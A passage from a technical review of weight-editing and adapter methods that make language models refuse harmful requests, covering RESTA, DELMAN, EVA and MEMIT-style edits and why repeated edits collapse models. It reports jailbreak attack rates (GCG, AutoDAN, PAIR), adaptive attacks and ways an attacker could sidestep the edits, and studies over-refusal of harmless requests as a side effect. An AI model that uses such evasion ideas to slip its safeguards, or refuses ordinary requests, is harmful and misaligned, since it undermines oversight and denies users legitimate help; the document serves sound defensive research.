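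In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria instead add a safety vector to a model that has become less safe through fine-tuning for another purpose. They applied this method, RESTA, after both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning on tasks that included Hindi and Chinese instructions, code and mathematics. As Lowet and Kurzeja point out, such methods transfer safety that a trained model already has.

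Lowet and Kurzeja create the safety vector from new training data and come closest to comparing weight arithmetic with plain fine-tuning. They had a Claude model write about 18,000 documents, both advice conversations and stories, in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. The documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. A second set came from nearly the same process but used a handbook on careful work that says nothing about values. They trained one small LoRA adapter on each set and subtracted:

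$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

$C$ is the constitution adapter and $K$ is the control. Subtraction should cancel the effects they share, such as changes in style. One shared effect was harmful, since control training alone made Qwen3.5-4B easier to jailbreak.

Training on the constitution documents alone raised defence success by about 15 points against attacks that build up over several turns, and subtracting the control raised the gain to about 30. These figures also cover a version that steers activations instead of changing weights. The gain after subtraction was more than three times that from steering along the refusal direction. Against attacks from a fixed list, however, the refusal direction, the adapters and a simple safety prompt performed about equally well.

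The subtracted adapter barely changed scores on MMLU or GSM8K, but coding and tool use got worse. It also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as the refusal direction did. Developers can reduce these refusals by lowering $\alpha$, but this also weakens protection. At every strength that Lowet and Kurzeja tried, the adapter balanced multi-turn defence against over-refusal better than the refusal direction did.

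The effects were smaller and less consistent in models of up to 8 billion parameters from three other families. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare the adapters with full fine-tuning. They suspect that the adapters would add less to a model whose ordinary training already included similar documents.

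## Calculating new weights that link harmful concepts to refusal

ROSI and ProFS apply the same few directions to every request. Formulas originally developed to correct facts are more selective. They change an MLP block's output for one particular key and are designed to leave its output for other keys unchanged. DELMAN and its successor EVA use such a formula to make words like "hack" or "bomb" lead to a refusal.

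### From one fact to thousands

ROME, which rewrites a single fact, forces one key to retrieve one new value exactly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and balances the new facts against what the weight matrix already stores.

The derivation treats the second MLP matrix $W$ as a memory that fits its old key-value pairs with the smallest possible squared error. The new matrix should fit the old pairs and the new ones together:

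$$\hat W = \arg\min_{M}\Big(\sum_{\text{old}}\lVert Mk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{new}}\lVert Mk_j - v_j\rVert^2\Big)$$

Put the new keys in the columns of $K$ and their values in $V$, and do the same for the old pairs with $K_0$ and $V_0$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W\,(C + KK^T) = V_0K_0^T + VK^T, \qquad C = K_0K_0^T$$

Because $W$ already fits the old pairs, $WC = V_0K_0^T$. Subtracting $W(C + KK^T)$ from both sides then leaves

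$$\hat W = W + RK^T\,(C + KK^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK$$

$R$ is the residual, the gap between the block's desired and current outputs for each new key. Nobody has a list of a model's old keys, so MEMIT estimates $C$ by averaging $kk^T$ over a sample of ordinary text and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant preserves more of the old behaviour but weakens the edit.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8 matter most for recalling facts. MEMIT closes a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on, remeasuring the activations after each step. Each layer therefore contributes a roughly equal share, and no single matrix has to change much.

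In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and 89.7 per cent when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, reached only 21.0 per cent on the new facts and lost nearly all accuracy on unrelated facts. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.6 per cent on the new facts.

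### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula protects. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, so that $C = \text{diag}(9, 1)$, and a harmful word has the key $k = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the first coordinate of the block's output favour complying and the second favour refusing. The residual $r = (-0.6, 1.2)$ then asks for less of the first and more of the second. The formula needs

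$$C + kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 9.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k^T(C + kk^T)^{-1} \approx (0.040,\ 0.476)$$

For any input $(x_1, x_2)$, the edit therefore adds $(0.040x_1 + 0.476x_2)\,r$. The coefficient of $r$ is about 0.40 for the harmful key, so the edit applies 40 per cent of the requested change. The first column of figures below gives this coefficient for the harmful key and two harmless ones. The other columns give it under different conditions.

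| Key | MEMIT formula | Same, with $C = \text{diag}(1, 1)$ | ROME formula | MEMIT, ten copies of the harmful key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Harmless, common direction (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Harmless, rare direction (0, 1) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.03 |

The covariance matrix cuts the disturbance along the common direction from 0.30 to 0.04, but it does so by moving the edit onto the rare direction. The harmless key $(0, 1)$ moves further towards refusal than the harmful key does, because it lies wholly along the rare direction, which the formula leaves free to change.

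The edited model may refuse a harmless request if the request produces a key that overlaps with the harmful keys and rarely appears in the text used to estimate $C$. DELMAN and EVA estimate $C$ from Wikipedia, so requests that are unlike encyclopedia text may be less protected against over-refusal.

The last column is closer to practice because these methods edit many harmful words at once. If the words have similar keys, those keys reinforce one another, and nearly the full change takes effect on the harmless key as well as the harmful ones.

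### DELMAN: a harmful word in place of a fact's subject

ROME and MEMIT can't make a model safer in their current form. Dong and colleagues point out that these methods target separate facts, whereas harmful answers are a broad class of behaviour. The methods use a fact's subject, such as a person's name, to locate the key, but the behaviour of answering harmful requests has no such subject.

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, supply one by picking out the word that makes each request harmful. Yi Wang led the work on both DELMAN and EVA, while DINM came from a different group. DELMAN starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and has five steps:

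1. **Extract the word.** GPT-4 reads each request and returns the word or phrase that contributes most to the harm.
2. **Vary the context.** GPT-4 writes five sentences of 15 to 30 words that contain this word.
3. **Average the keys.** The model reads the sentences, and the average of its activations at the word gives the key $k^*$.
4. **Find a value.** With the weights frozen, 25 steps of gradient descent find an output vector $v^*$ that makes the model refuse the original request.
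5. **Update the weights.** The MEMIT formula changes the second MLP matrix in layers 7 and 8 of a 32-layer model.

The fourth step minimises

$$-\log P_v(Y\mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_v(\cdot\mid q_u)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid q_u)\big)$$

where $P_v$ is the model with $v$ in place of the MLP block's output at the harmful word, and $q$ is the harmful request. The target $Y$ is always the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The KL penalty uses a neutral question $q_u$ of the form "What is a bomb?", to which the model should respond as before. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.0625.

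The penalty is hard to satisfy because the edited matrix is linear and returns the same value whenever it receives the same key. It can't distinguish a bomb threat from a history question if both produce the same key at "bomb". DELMAN averages over contexts to get a key that depends on the word and not on its surroundings, and its prompt for the second step tells GPT-4 to keep the sentences harmless. Later layers therefore have to do most of the distinguishing between good and bad uses. The optimisation searches for a value that those layers turn into a refusal when the rest of the request is harmful, but not when the user asks for a definition.

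Wang and colleagues chose the layers based on research on factual recall and did not search for the ones that matter most to refusal in their models. They also describe the least-squares problem as if the harmful key had to retrieve the refusal value exactly, as in ROME. However, they use MEMIT's formula, which only brings the result close to the refusal value, as they acknowledge in the later EVA paper.

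### How much the choice of word matters

DELMAN is based on the idea that jailbreaks disguise a request but must still refer to the harmful concept somewhere, so an edit at that concept should stop them all. Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of word matters in two experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat. In one, they replaced the GPT model that chose the words with weaker models, which often picked different ones. In the other, they ignored harm and used the third word from the end of each request. The attack success rates are averages over GCG attacks on four test sets.

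| Source of the edited words | Words shared with GPT-4o's choice | ASR, GCG | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 43.0% | 6.89 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.25% | 6.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.3% | 0.5% | 6.12 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 54.5% | 1.75% | 5.39 |
| Third word from the end | – | 1.5% | 5.09 |

Edits at words chosen by position alone stopped almost as many attacks as edits at words chosen for their harmfulness. Most of the resistance on Llama-2-7B-chat therefore doesn't depend on finding the harmful concept. It may come from a general shift towards refusal, which an edit at almost any word in the request can produce. Choosing harmful words mainly protects capability, because such words seldom occur in ordinary requests. Llama-2-7B-chat already refuses readily, so the result might differ on a model with weaker safety training, such as Vicuna.

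Mapping every harmful word to the same refusal sentence blocked far more attacks than mapping each one to a refusal written for that request. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time before the edit, 0.75 per cent with the single sentence and 21.25 per cent with the tailored refusals. MT-Bench scores were nearly equal, at 7.44 for the single sentence and 7.51 for the tailored refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few matrices don't have the capacity for many different refusals, and that a single target makes all the changes pull in one direction.

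They also tried two other measures of drift in place of KL divergence. On Vicuna, these gave similar ASRs but lower MT-Bench scores (6.44 and 6.63, compared with 6.84 for KL divergence). They did not report results without a drift penalty, so the penalty's total contribution is unknown.

### EVA against fine-tuning on five models

EVA applies DELMAN's method to more models and extends it to images. Its results for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat come from the DELMAN paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Wang and colleagues tested each defence against the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on four sets of harmful requests, and used a trained classifier to judge the answers. One set, HarmBench, also supplied the requests used for the edit.

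The comparison on Vicuna-7B includes LoRA, LED (which trains selected layers), circuit breakers (which fine-tune the model's activations) and SafeDecoding (which changes how the model picks words).

| Vicuna-7B | Average ASR | MT-Bench | Hours to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.1% | 6.77 | – |
| LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 1.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% | 6.61 | 0.6 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 6.2 |
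| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 5.25 | 1.0 |
| EVA | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.4 |

EVA has the best figure in every column, but its lead in safety over the two strongest baselines is small. Roughly ten more attacks in 1,500 succeeded against circuit breakers than against EVA. Two-thirds of the gap to LED comes from one combination, GCG on the JailbreakBench requests, where attacks succeeded 34 per cent of the time against LED and 17 per cent against EVA. LED resisted PAIR slightly better than EVA did. The main difference on Vicuna is that EVA preserved conversation quality, while circuit breakers and LED badly damaged it.

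Against LoRA the position is reversed on most of the other models. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

| | No defence | LoRA | LED | Circuit breakers | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.77 | 5.64 | 3.70 | 5.25 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.89 | 6.90 | 5.80 | 6.05 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.93 | 7.54 | 7.09 | 5.98 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.79 | 8.14 | 7.29 | 7.21 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.82 | 8.39 | 7.87 | 7.91 | 8.48 |
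| Average change | – | −0.32 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −0.36 |

LoRA kept a higher score than EVA on three of the five models, and the average loss of capability was about the same for both. The EVA paper marks the best score for each model in bold but excludes LoRA from this comparison. The earlier paper's reason for excluding LoRA is that it had the highest ASR. The exclusion is fair as a judgement of the overall trade-off, but it hides that this fine-tuning baseline preserved capability about as well as the edit. EVA's advantage over LoRA is in safety. On Llama-2, for example, the average ASR was 0.1 per cent with EVA and 8.6 per cent with LoRA.

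Seven further tests cover skills such as answering questions about a passage, recognising names and summarising. EVA's losses were mostly small, but every model scored lower on answering questions about a passage and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. Mistral's scores dropped the most, falling from 0.255 to 0.205 on summarising and from 0.498 to 0.444 on name recognition, while the LoRA version scored 0.258 and 0.495.

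### Problems with the comparison

The LoRA scores for Vicuna and Llama-2 appear to be swapped on these seven tests. At recognising names, unedited Vicuna scores 0.287 and unedited Llama-2 scores 0.187, but with LoRA, Vicuna scores 0.177 and Llama-2 scores 0.288. On all seven tests, each LoRA model scores within 0.013 of the other model's unedited version. If the rows are swapped, LoRA barely changed either model's performance on these tests.

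The two models' MT-Bench scores for LoRA may also have been swapped. If so, LoRA would score 6.90 on Vicuna, just above EVA, and only 5.64 on Llama-2. The unedited models score too similarly on MT-Bench for us to tell from the scores alone.

The scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, are also odd. The unedited models score between 0.94 and 0.99, although models like Llama-2-7B ordinarily solve well under half of the problems. Mistral comes last at 0.941, behind Llama-2 at 0.977, even though Mistral does better on most of the other tests.

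The DELMAN appendix describes the measure only as solution accuracy. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same seven tasks and one more, suggests a likely explanation for the near-perfect scores. Its GSM8K prompt has a slot for a hint between the question and the request for a final number. If Wang and colleagues reused that prompt and filled the slot with a worked solution, their models only had to copy the answer. This is an inference, but even if it is wrong, scores so close to the maximum aren't evidence that an edit preserved reasoning. The EVA paper still counts reasoning among the skills that improved, based on changes such as 0.983 to 0.985.

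On their project page, Wang and colleagues say that EVA's code for language models is still to be released and refer readers to DELMAN's code in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues also ran the baselines at default or suggested settings, without tuning them to balance safety and capability. They trained LoRA on the same 200 harmful requests in a single pass of about 25 weight updates, at learning rates that are high for LoRA. They mention no ordinary conversations in the training data. The 1.5 hours that the EVA paper reports for LoRA is hard to reconcile with such a short run, since Obidov and colleagues trained LoRA on 120 examples in about seven minutes, though perhaps on faster hardware.

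The training targets also differed. LoRA and LED learned a separate refusal for each request, written by GPT-4, while EVA used the same sentence for every request. Wang and colleagues say they avoided a single sentence for LoRA because the model would end up producing nothing else. That is a reasonable worry when every training example is a refusal, but mixing in ordinary examples would reduce the risk. In the Llama-3.1 test, request-specific refusals raised EVA's ASR from 0.75 to 21.25 per cent. Some of EVA's lead may therefore come from the choice of target rather than from editing.

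LED and circuit breakers reduced capability far more in Wang and colleagues' tests than in tests by the methods' own developers. Wang and colleagues had to reimplement LED because its code was not available, and their version lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score by more than a point, compared with less than a tenth of a point in the original paper. Circuit breakers lowered Mistral's score by nearly two points, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured a drop of 0.07. Developers have reason to present their methods well, so the actual losses may lie between the two sets of results. The discrepancy matters because EVA's advantage over these two methods is almost entirely in capability.

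None of EVA's tests measures refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and good scores on ordinary tasks don't show that a model avoids them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several defences on a different kind of language model. Two of them refused fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding problems but raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of safe requests designed to resemble dangerous ones.

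### Attacks aimed at the edited model

The results so far come from attack prompts that worked on, or at least targeted, the undefended model. Wang and colleagues also used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to generate new prompts against each edited model.

| | No defence | EVA, reused attacks | EVA, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
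| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

EVA still blocked most attacks. The average attack success rate rose most on Qwen2.5-7B, by more than ninefold, and GCG and AutoDAN reached 22 to 23 per cent on one of the four sets of requests. The earlier near-zero rate on that model had therefore depended heavily on attackers not adjusting to the edit. Rates on the two Llama models stayed close to zero.

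These attacks used the same settings as before, with no extra attempts and no strategy adapted to exploit EVA. An attacker who knew about the edit could look for prompts that avoid the edited words or begin with something other than the one refusal sentence.

The adaptive test covers only EVA and the undefended models, so it doesn't show whether LoRA, LED or circuit breakers would have held up better or worse. On Vicuna, the differences between EVA and both LED and circuit breakers are smaller than the increase caused by adaptive attacks.

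### Transfer between kinds of harm

HarmBench sorts its requests into six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. When Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2 using one category at a time, the model often became more resistant to attacks in the others. For instance, an edit based on chemical and biological harm also made attacks requesting misinformation succeed less often.

They attribute this to the similarity of the keys. When they projected the keys of harmful words onto two dimensions, the points from different categories and datasets largely overlapped. An edit to one group should then affect the rest, as in the last column of the worked example. But the keys have thousands of dimensions, and keys that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the full space.

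The test with words chosen by position also weakens this explanation. Those words shared no harmful meaning, and Wang and colleagues found that the words' keys and values were distributed differently from those of harmful words. Yet the edit still protected the model on all four datasets. As with DINM, a general tendency to refuse could explain the transfer.

A developer could also use the method to patch a model repeatedly as new attacks appear. In two trials on Llama-2, Wang and colleagues made four edits in a row, each based on a single category from a different dataset. GCG attacks then succeeded 0 to 10 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 0 to 1 per cent after a single edit with all 200 requests. MT-Bench scores were slightly higher, at 6.35 and 6.64. Four edits are too few to show the damage that accumulates over hundreds.

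### Images

Vision-language models turn an image into a series of vectors and process them along with the words. An attacker can exploit this by writing a harmful instruction inside an image, or by pairing an innocent question with a harmful image. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second key for each request, taken from the piece of the image that the harmful word attends to most, and link it to refusal too.

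On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attacks that combined harmful pictures with pictures of text succeeded 51 per cent of the time before the EVA edit and never after it. The model's score on a general test of image understanding fell only from 56.9 to 55.5. With VLGuard, a fine-tuning method, 11 per cent of these attacks succeeded and the model scored 46.6 on that test, but it did better than with EVA on two other tests of capability. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks that make small changes to the pixels succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time before the edit and never after it. New attacks against the edited model raised the success rate to 12.5 per cent.

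General capability depends heavily on how many pieces of the image are edited and which ones. When Wang and colleagues edited two pieces instead of one, InternVL3.5-8B's capability score fell from 69.3 to 45.4, and with three it fell to 19.7. In Qwen2.5-VL, editing a single randomly chosen piece cut the attack success rate to zero but left a capability score of only 10.4.

### Harmful requests without harmful words

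EVA assumes that a harmful request always refers to a harmful concept, openly or by implication. Suppose someone asks for a friendly message that will persuade an elderly neighbour to read out the code their bank has just sent. This is a request for help with fraud, but none of its words are harmful. If the extraction step picked "bank" or "code", the edit would make the model more likely to refuse ordinary questions about banking and programming, and if it picked nothing, the edit would have no key.

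PAIR gives some evidence of whether the edit still works when a request is reworded, since it rewrites requests and can replace the words that the edit targets. With reused attacks, PAIR succeeded about 4 per cent of the time on average across the five edited models, slightly more than GCG at 3 per cent. When both ran afresh, PAIR averaged about 6 per cent and GCG 7, although PAIR still did better on Mistral, at 11 per cent against 6. Rewriting a request therefore seldom defeated the edit. This is encouraging for EVA, but the same result could occur if the edit had made the model more likely to refuse in general. The results also provide little evidence about requests that had no harmful word to begin with, because the test sets consist mostly of openly harmful requests.

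The opposite case is a harmless request that contains a harmful word, such as a question about bomb disposal or about stopping a stalker from hacking a phone. A word's key depends only on that word and the ones before it, so in "bomb disposal" the edited layers process "bomb" without any information about "disposal". The new value enters the residual stream whatever follows, and later layers have to identify the request as safe. DELMAN's penalty trains for this using only questions that ask what the harmful thing is. It doesn't cover requests for advice, fiction or history, and EVA's tests don't include them.

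Negated requests would be a useful check of whether a safety edit has captured harmful intent or only certain words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that nothing in current editing methods guarantees that an edit works through meaning, and that it may instead rely on shortcuts like those that adversarial attacks exploit. One of its tests negates the question. An edit that had captured only the word "weapon" would treat a request for help making one the same as a question about how to avoid making one by accident, while an edit that had captured harmful intent would refuse the first and answer the second.

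Another approach is to apply the edit only when the model's activations indicate a harmful request. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) introduced ToxEdit, which does this to avoid affecting harmless requests. It keeps both the original MLP block and an edited copy, and a detector sends each request through one of them. In its developers' tests, ToxEdit beat earlier editing methods on both safety and general capability. But the detector has to run with the model, so ToxEdit loses one of the main advantages of a weight edit, which is that the edited model has the same structure and needs the same compute as the original.

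## How weight edits damage general capability

A model can lose the ability to do arithmetic, or even to write sentences, after many edits of the kind DELMAN and EVA make. This can happen even though these methods change only a few matrices and use a formula designed to preserve the model's behavior on other inputs. Studies have documented the damage after edits to facts, not refusals. The finding still matters for safety because several safety edits use the same formula, and nobody has tested those edits in comparably long sequences.

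An edit can reach unrelated tasks because the model uses the same matrix for every token of every prompt. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, split the change that MEMIT makes for a single fact into two vectors:

$$\Delta = \alpha\beta^T, \qquad \Delta x = (\beta\cdot x)\,\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the intended change in the block's output, and $\beta$ determines how strongly an input $x$ triggers it. Ideally $\beta\cdot x$ would be zero for every input except the edited key, but few inputs are exactly at right angles to $\beta$.

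Suppose a request for a cake recipe triggers each edit at 0.05 of its full strength. One edit probably has no visible effect on the output. After 1,000 edits of equal size, the shifts add up to about 1.6 full edits ($0.05\times\sqrt{1000}$) if they point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, or to 50 if they all point the same way.

### How quickly the damage appears

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues changed facts one at a time and tested the models on knowledge, mathematics, reading and reasoning. On Llama-2-7B, most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits, but the worst, KN, which edits individual neurons, ruined the model in fewer than ten. With more edits, ROME also damaged the model badly, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, did no visible harm even after hundreds.

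After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect. Chat models lost capability more slowly than base models. Larger models lost less capability under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Different abilities declined at about the same rate, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of particular facts.

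Damage depends on more than the number of edits. Using MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single calculation barely affected unrelated facts. When edits are made in sequence, each calculation starts from a matrix that earlier edits have already changed, but still relies on statistics from the original model. The batch and sequential results come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

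In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a collapse after far fewer edits. They corrected medical exam answers one after another in three models, comparing MEMIT with the method from *AlphaEdit* (2024), which limits each edit to directions that are barely active when the model processes ordinary text.

| Model | Test | Unedited | MEMIT, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits | AlphaEdit, 100 edits |
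|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 51.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| | GSM8K | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| | TruthfulQA | 54.1 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| | GSM8K | 64.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| | TruthfulQA | 49.7 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
| | GSM8K | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 |
| | TruthfulQA | 64.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 |

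After 50 MEMIT edits, the two Llama models produced nonsense such as random punctuation. Qwen withstood more edits, but by 100 it could solve hardly any mathematics problems.

Models that could no longer write a sentence still scored close to their original level on TruthfulQA, presumably because multiple-choice scoring can fail to detect this problem, as it can with over-refusal. A safety study that measured capability only with multiple-choice scoring could therefore overlook a model's complete loss of the ability to write.

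AlphaEdit preserved most of these abilities but did some damage to knowledge related to the edits. Accuracy on the medical subjects in MMLU fell by 9.5 points for the larger Llama and by 28.3 points for Qwen.

### Why repeated edits break a model

Cao and colleagues blame interference between edits. If $k_e$ is the key for edit $e$, they measure the interference it suffers as

$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\lVert\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta_e k_e\rVert^2$$

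The noise for a key is zero if no other edit affects that key. On GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, editing success fell as the average noise rose, and dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level.

Expanding the formula shows that noise depends on how strongly one edit's key triggers another edit ($k_e\cdot\beta_i$) and how much the two edits' output changes overlap ($\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j$). Edits made with AlphaEdit trigger one another much less than those made with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's success rate still falls in long sequences. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed DeltaEdit, which also keeps each new $\alpha$ nearly at right angles to earlier ones once interference passes a threshold. Their noise measure covers only the keys of edited facts, so it provides direct evidence of why edits overwrite one another, but it explains the loss of arithmetic ability only if ordinary inputs trigger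 the edits in a similar way.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, look instead at the edited matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple mappings:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Each mapping reads the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$, with a strength given by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Ma and colleagues ask how far a stored key $k$ would have to move to retrieve its old value after an edit. They prove an upper limit whose main term is roughly

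$$\frac{\lVert\Delta k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert} \lesssim \kappa\,\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

If each edit raises the weight matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest), the 201st edit can do more damage than a first edit of the same size. To test whether the condition number rises, researchers edited Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. Under all three, the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest barely changed, so the condition number rose steeply.

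Ma and colleagues' remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the summed edits, which they argue mostly hold redundant information. For example, if an editor wrote the same fact $N$ times, the largest singular value of the total change would be $N$ times that of one edit. In tests on three models, PRUNE preserved much of the general ability that the edits would otherwise have destroyed, and nearly all the edits still worked. These results support the explanation, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, and damage need not rise when the limit does.

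Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, argue that edits destroy the matrix's dominant directions, the ones with the largest singular values. They ran three experiments on the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B, measuring general ability with tasks from GLUE, a set of short language tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same:

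- **Keeping only the strongest directions.** They rebuilt the matrices from the top directions that account for 5 per cent of the sum of the singular values. The model recovered about 62.6 per cent of its original performance.
- **Adding noise.** They disturbed different groups of input directions by the same total amount. Noise in the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest did almost nothing.
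- **Editing repeatedly.** They made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20, when the dominant directions had rotated nearly to right angles with their original positions.

The noise experiment is the best causal evidence for any of these explanations, because the researchers chose which directions to disturb and kept the size of the disturbance fixed. The editing experiment shows only a correlation, and the timing does not match perfectly, because performance was already falling when the overall similarity of the dominant part of the matrix dropped sharply, after about round 15.

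Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, make nearly the opposite argument about the model's activations. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they examined, activations varied at least four million times more along the strongest direction than along the weakest. A small shift can therefore be huge in comparison with what is normal for a weak direction. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is

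$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled inputs and $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ is the typical size of the activations along that direction. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where activations are typically around 10, but where they are typically around 0.001 it is ten times the normal size. Ren and colleagues call this concentration of variation dimensional collapse. They predict that relative distortion in weak directions will grow in proportion to the number of edits if the edits push the same way, and that it may grow faster once the directions themselves start to drift.

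To test the link with behaviour, Ren and colleagues correlated the typical relative change with editing performance. For ROME and MEMIT, larger changes were associated with less reliable edits (correlations of −0.86 and −0.96) and more damage to unrelated facts (−0.91 and −0.73). For AlphaEdit, neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The evidence is limited, since the reported p-values imply only nine measurements per method, and anything that grows with the number of edits would also correlate with declining performance. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

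The condition-number and dominant-direction explanations may describe the same event. If repeated edits add a few very strong mappings to a matrix, the largest singular value grows and the new mappings displace the old dominant ones. The theory about weak directions is harder to reconcile with the noise experiment, in which disturbing weak directions did almost no harm. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns directions in the weights and the other directions in the activations, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that weak directions carry important information. But a large relative change matters only if later layers respond to it, and the correlations Ren and colleagues report do not establish that those layers do.

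### Restricting where an edit can act

AlphaEdit tries to make an edit invisible to ordinary inputs. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys that ordinary text produces. The method finds the directions these keys do not use, known as their null space, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector in that space:

$$K_0K_0^T = U\Lambda U^T, \qquad P = U_0U_0^T$$

The columns of $U_0$ are the directions whose entries in $\Lambda$ are zero, or close enough to count as zero. The update is then

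$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\left(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

As in the MEMIT formula, $R$ is the gap between the desired and current outputs for the new keys $K_1$. The added term penalizes changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. Since $PK_0 = 0$, the edited matrix gives the same output as before for every key in $K_0$.

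Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example used earlier for MEMIT, ordinary text uses only the first direction, so AlphaEdit's $P$ keeps only the second, and let $\lambda = 1$. For the harmful key $(0.6, 0.8)$, the edit applies 39 per cent of the requested change, about as much as MEMIT did. An ordinary input $(1, 0)$ receives none of the change, compared with 4 per cent under MEMIT. But a harmless input along the rare direction, $(0, 1)$, still receives 49 per cent, because AlphaEdit protects only what its sample of ordinary text covers.

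Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that general abilities stay largely intact for up to 3,000 edits, the limit of the original tests. When they continued to 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B began to decline at around 5,000, and its MMLU score eventually fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that look similar, also dropped after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J held up much better.

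Some of Suresh and Hariharan's other results are hard to interpret. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested rated the new fact as more likely than the old one only about half the time, which is roughly chance level, but GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent by 10,000 edits. They could not tell whether GPT-J had recovered or the evaluation was faulty. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even in models whose probability-based scores matched those in the original paper, and could not rule out a bug in the released code.

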